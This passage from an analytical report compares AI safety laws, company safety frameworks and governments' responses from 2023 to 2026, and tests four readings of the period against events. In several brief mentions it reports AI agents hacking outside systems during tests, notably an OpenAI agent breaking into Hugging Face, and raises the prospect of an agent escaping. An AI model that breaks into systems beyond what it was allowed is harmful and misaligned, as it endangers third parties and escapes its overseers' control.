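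Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. The EU is best placed to do this because the Commission can change its threshold, and designate models below it, without new legislation. California's legislature would have to act to do either. CSIS notes that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to lawmakers on dangerous smaller developers and propose responses, but the final law leaves this out.

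### Did the laws cause the changes?

The order of events suggests that lawmakers mostly copied what companies were already doing, which makes compliance easy. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and California's law came more than a year later. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative also found that the companies' frameworks closely aligned with the EU's Code.

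Anthropic's risk reports fit this account. The company released its first in October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53. But Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later adopt in its own policy. In early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). California's law did not require the companies to take part.

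The main reply, from AEI, is that mandated transparency holds developers to commitments they might otherwise drop. Companies had shown that they would revise their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google, by contrast, expanded its framework that September, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

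SB 53 has not prevented such changes. In early 2026, with the law in force, Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version that dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. That commitment was perhaps the strongest any leading developer had made. The law allowed Anthropic to make material changes to the framework it relied on for compliance, as long as it published and justified them.

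Anthropic had also written a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Calvin's charge that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of Mythos, and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

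Still, the second document shows how the law can work against its purpose. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can break a promise in its main policy without violating the law, unless the promise amounts to a misleading statement. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the enforceable document short and vague and to put ambitious promises elsewhere.

Some of the clearest cases of companies slowing development for safety came in the summer of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026). Eleven days later it announced a broader slowdown while it rebuilt its research and training systems, because one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test, according to X-Risk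 Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026). Cotra notes that Anthropic also slowed some of its reinforcement learning. No regulator had ordered these slowdowns. SB 53 may have contributed, since it penalises a company that ignores its own framework, but the public explanation was the incidents.

The rules probably matter most for companies that would have done less without them. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, then signed the EU's Code, which requires a framework from any signatory with a frontier model. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Office can still fine it if it can't show how it handles the risks of a model in the EU's heavier tier.

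## How do the rival readings of the period hold up?

Analysts interpret the same summits, orders and laws differently. Some think that rules accumulated, some that governments abandoned safety, some that policy moved only after alarms, and some that authority over AI mostly changed hands. We can compare these views by working out what their holders would have expected in January 2025, just after Trump revoked Biden's order, and checking that against the situation in December 2026. Few of these analysts made predictions at the time, so most of the forecasts below are reconstructions, and the test is a little unfair to all four views.

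### Accumulation: the rules grew alike

The best case for accumulation comes from CSIS, which compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included the same four duties for developers: to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks.

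CSIS describes a "coevolution" of American and EU rules, in which many of the same people and firms worked on all the texts between late 2023 and 2025, and doesn't think that American lawmakers copied Brussels. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, soon after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing the group that drafted the EU Code's measures for reducing risk. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, some of the campaign groups involved had the same funders, and the same few companies commented on every text.

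This history makes the agreement weaker evidence that the rules are right. It would count for a lot if several governments had studied the problem separately and reached the same answer. A small community that writes similar texts several times will also repeat its mistakes, and the compute threshold of 10^26 may be one of them. But the same history helps explain why the ideas survived, because when one bill or order failed, the people behind it took their drafts elsewhere.

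Someone who believed in accumulation in January 2025 would have expected the EU's duties on frontier models to start on time, more states to legislate, and later laws to be stricter than earlier ones. The first two happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found two jurisdictions whose rules referred to safety frameworks, the EU and California. New York then passed a law that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as nearly the same as California's, with some stronger parts, and Illinois later passed one too. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws together are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act.

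The expectation that laws would become stricter was mostly wrong, with Illinois's audits the main exception. State bills lost their most controversial parts as they advanced. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved to match SB 53 once California had settled on a light version of it. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator". No state has enacted SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, or a general ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. The new rules mainly cover what companies must document, and much less what they may release.

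### Reversal: safety went out of favour

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) opens by noting that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had written a code of conduct asking developers to test for biological threats. Kraus found the same change elsewhere. A pledge by AI companies to protect elections expired at the end of 2024, and the next Munich Security Conference did not try to replace it. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted more risk in doing so.

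Others have made similar arguments about particular governments and companies. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with building the early consensus but says it then took a "sharp turn". CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* sums up the promise made in New Delhi as growth and diffusion, "not restraint". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses companies of insisting throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation, then changing course.

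Trump's return can't explain all of this. Kraus points out that France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, then opposed binding rules for them about 18 months later. By then it had Mistral to protect, and Trump was still out of office. Another cause, Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, is that the successes of 2023 depended on reaching leaders such as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, during their first serious encounters with AI. If so, the method was bound to weaken as politicians formed their own views.

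Some people agree that policy reversed and welcome the change. R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* argued in January 2025 that Biden had gone "too far, too fast". Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, called the new policy a "much-needed course-correction" and asked Congress to block most new AI rules temporarily. Thierer argued that a pause would give small firms room to experiment and let officials find out which problems were real before writing rules about them. Congress had set similar limits before, including on internet taxes in 1998 and on safety rules for private human spaceflight in 2004. In August 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).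 He said that five American companies were competing closely and that no single model had a clear lead, though he allowed that this could change.

Someone who in January 2025 expected a lasting reversal would probably have predicted that the US institute would close, that the EU would postpone its frontier duties, and that state frontier laws would fail or Congress would displace them. None of that had happened by December 2026, though they would have been right about the summits and the lack of a federal duty to report. The R Street Institute did better than most on the US institute, foreseeing that it would be hard to remove because people in Congress and industry wanted something like it.

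Kraus listed new state laws among the counterexamples but called them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". Seven weeks later, Newsom signed SB 53. The reversal view is also stronger for AI policy in general than for frontier models. In March 2026, *Becoming Ungovernable* described the latest steps by the US, the EU and the UK as three retreats, but the UK's step concerned copyright in training data, and the EU's changes to the AI Act did not change the duties for frontier models.

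Among those who welcomed the change, Sacks had argued mainly against the fear that one model would dominate. Close competition does not stop an agent from breaking into another company's servers, and it may encourage the haste that lets one escape. Sacks still opposed a regulator in August 2026, when, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compared it to the American offices that issue driving licences and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval. By then some of the administration's natural allies thought it had changed sides. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) objected even to the voluntary order of June, partly because the order was so vague about security.

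### Reaction: governments move when something scares them

In July 2026 Bullock described a "remarkable shift" in American policy since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI were soon asking for early access to models. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talking about releasing some models only after "they've been proven safe". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts this with the time of Vance's speech in Paris, when many Trump officials believed that fears about AI were greatly exaggerated.

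About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applied the same idea to international rules, arguing that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing had become too serious. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to start building an international AI agency now.

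Someone who held this view in January 2025 would have forecast a long quiet spell, then a scare, then a burst of activity. That forecast fits the White House very well but other governments badly. In the fifteen months before Mythos, the EU's duties on models took effect and California and New York passed their laws, without a comparable scare to prompt them. Counting these laws as a slow response to ChatGPT would make the theory almost impossible to disprove, because if a scare can take three years to produce a law, almost any law can be traced to one.

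Alarm also doesn't always push policy in the same direction. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington in January 2025, and Kraus describes how it strengthened the case for racing China. In May 2026, about six weeks after Mythos, Trump called off the signing of his testing order, which Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes to lobbying. The version he signed in June called for far less access than earlier drafts. Mythos put the subject on the agenda but didn't determine what the order contained. The summer's break-ins were even more alarming, and they led to an accord that imposed no legal duties.

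### Relocation: the authority moved

Shortly after the Paris summit, RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggested that the summits might no longer play the role their founders intended, and that a narrower focus on security risks might be more practical. RUSI is a British defence think tank and may have been inclined towards that view, but the suggestion was close to a forecast, and a good one. By the middle of 2026 the NSA was to decide which models counted as dangerous. Bullock warned that without a new statute, security agencies would go on handling such models in a "case-by-case, and increasingly securitized manner". Meanwhile, the states had written most of the American AI law.

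Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives an example of how this affected other countries. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the American export directive took it away days later. Officials in Washington decided what European testers could see, and no summit or network of institutes had a role in the decision.

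Anyone who expected relocation in January 2025 would have predicted emptier summits, busier state legislatures and more testing behind closed doors. All three predictions came true, the best record of the four readings. The relocation reading fails mainly in the EU, where the power to examine models went to the AI Office, a civilian body that publishes at least some of what it does. The civilian institute in Washington also kept its agreements with developers, even though the White House pushed it aside in June.

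This view leaves open whether the new authorities do more or less than the old ones. It also covers two quite different moves, since state laws require companies to publish documents while the NSA's benchmark is secret. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, so the agency that judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking also has a use for that ability. This probably makes the NSA a knowledgeable tester, but it may also lead the agency to care more about who else has the model than about how far anyone can control it.

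### The choice of dates decides much of the answer

Most of these writers were persuasive about the months just before they wrote. Kraus published in August 2025, after the Paris summit and before California enacted SB 53. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* appeared in March 2026, when Chatham House could still describe the EU as retreating and the US as shielding its industry from regulation. Bullock wrote in July, soon after the government forced two models off the market.

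The table applies the six tests from the start of this report to two periods, with the Paris summit as the dividing line.

| Test | November 2023 to February 2025 | February 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Fell: the US duty to report ended, and the EU's duties on models had not begun | Rose: duties in the EU and California took effect |
| Coverage | More companies made promises, but no frontier duty was in force at the end | Rose, though California's threshold misses most of the year's Claude models |
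| Technical capacity | Rose: the UK and US institutes began testing | Rose: AISI grew, more developers gave access, and the NSA took up testing |
| Enforcement | None | A little: the EU demanded information but fined nobody |
| Survival | Failed in Washington | State laws outlasted attempts to displace them, but no new party took over the White House |
| Pace | Probably fell further behind | Probably fell further behind |

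The period looks like a collapse if the account ends in February 2025, and like steady growth from almost nothing if it begins there. The assessment also depends on how laws are dated. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the most demanding frontier rules belong to the earlier period if laws are dated by adoption, and to the later one if they are dated by when companies first have to comply. Dating by compliance seems better for judging how governments dealt with the models of the time, but it hides that some of the growth after the Paris summit came from decisions politicians had made before it.

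### Rules can grow and still fall behind

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic suggests otherwise.

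The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at each rate between the political decision on a rule and the date the resulting duty takes effect.

| Rule | Wait | Growth at the older rate | Growth at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: political deal of December 2023 to power to fine, August 2026 | 32 months | 24-fold | 460-fold |
| New York: passage in June 2025 to start, January 2027 | 19 months | 7-fold | 38-fold |
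| Illinois: signature in July 2026 to first audit duty, January 2028 | 18 months | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| California: expansion of SB 53 in July 2025 to start, January 2026 | 6 months | 2-fold | 3-fold |

These figures are rough. METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and the upper end of its range for one leading model was 2.3 times its best estimate. A model that can work ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. Still, even at the older rate, the models that the EU can now fine companies over are far more capable than the ones its negotiators had in mind. Smaller laws are slow too. Congress took 445 days to pass an act on AI training for federal procurement staff, going by the figures in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), while fewer than 100 days separated OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.1.

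A slow response doesn't by itself prove that governments are losing ground. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions that people often confuse: important changes reaching users faster than anyone can assess them, and capability growing faster than control. The first can occur without the second, because existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour. Nobody has a common unit for capability and control, so a chart like METR's can't show whether the gap between them is widening.

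The distinction shows where delay does most harm. A duty to assess every new frontier model applies even to models that nobody had imagined when lawmakers wrote it, whereas a fixed number quickly becomes outdated. The threshold of 10^26 operations spread to three states just as it was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, so the amount of law grew while the law became less effective at regulating new models. The EU's exclusion for models still in testing has become outdated in a similar way.

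Tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in The Next Web (2026), found that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". Harder ones are expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the chief executive of a testing company that was asked for a benchmark built on unpublished software flaws says that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are bidding against him. At those prices, the entire $10 million that Congress set aside for CAISI would buy only 100 to 200 flaws. The NSA already looks for such flaws as part of its work, which may be one practical reason the testing moved there.

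*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists on European AI policy, and 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments over the next ten years. One respondent objected that regulation is meant to set the values a technology has to meet, so it doesn't need to keep up with each new product. That is a fair defence of general duties, but someone still has to check whether a model meets them.

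### What the period can show about extra time

The record can't settle whether more years would help governments prepare. It covers one short period, and there is no case of slower AI progress to compare it with. The effect of extra time is also hard to separate from the effects of elections and jumps in capability. California, for example, had a year to think between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, but in that year Trump also returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, and an expert group reported that models had become more dangerous. Nobody can say how much of the new law came from the extra year. The laws are also very new, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how they affect risk.

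The record shows that time alone is not enough. The EU, the UK and the US government had the same three years and faced the same models. The EU wrote binding duties but has few people to check compliance. The UK built a strong testing body but gave it no powers. The US government dropped its reporting duty and did not replace it for more than a year. At the federal level, that was fairly close to the learning period Thierer had asked for. In Bullock's account, it ended with officials "apparently caught by surprise" by what Anthropic's models could do and reaching for export controls that Congress had not designed for AI. A defender of the learning period could reply that it was never really tried, because the states kept legislating throughout.

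The evidence better supports the narrower claim that years help when governments use them to build institutions. Chatham House studied past crises and found that responses work best when they can use existing bodies, expertise and monitoring. Events in spring 2026 fit this finding. CAISI could sign agreements with three more developers within about a month of the Mythos announcement because it already had staff and a template contract. By contrast, the export directive had no prepared procedure behind it and lasted eighteen days. Bullock argues that governments can't build this kind of competence in days or even months. AISI took about three years to build its present staff, even with steady funding throughout.

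Under a deliberate slowdown, tests and thresholds would stay useful for longer than they have in these three years, so each year of work on them would achieve more. But there would probably be fewer scares, and if the reaction view is even partly right, politicians would then feel less pressure to do the work. Events since Bletchley don't show which effect would be larger.

The EU postponed its main high-risk rules by sixteen months, to December 2027, because the technical standards were late. The delay is a small test of whether extra time helps, though it concerns hiring tools and credit scoring instead of frontier models. If usable standards exist well before the new deadline, the standards bodies probably did need the time, but if the standards are late again, the bodies lacked something other than time.
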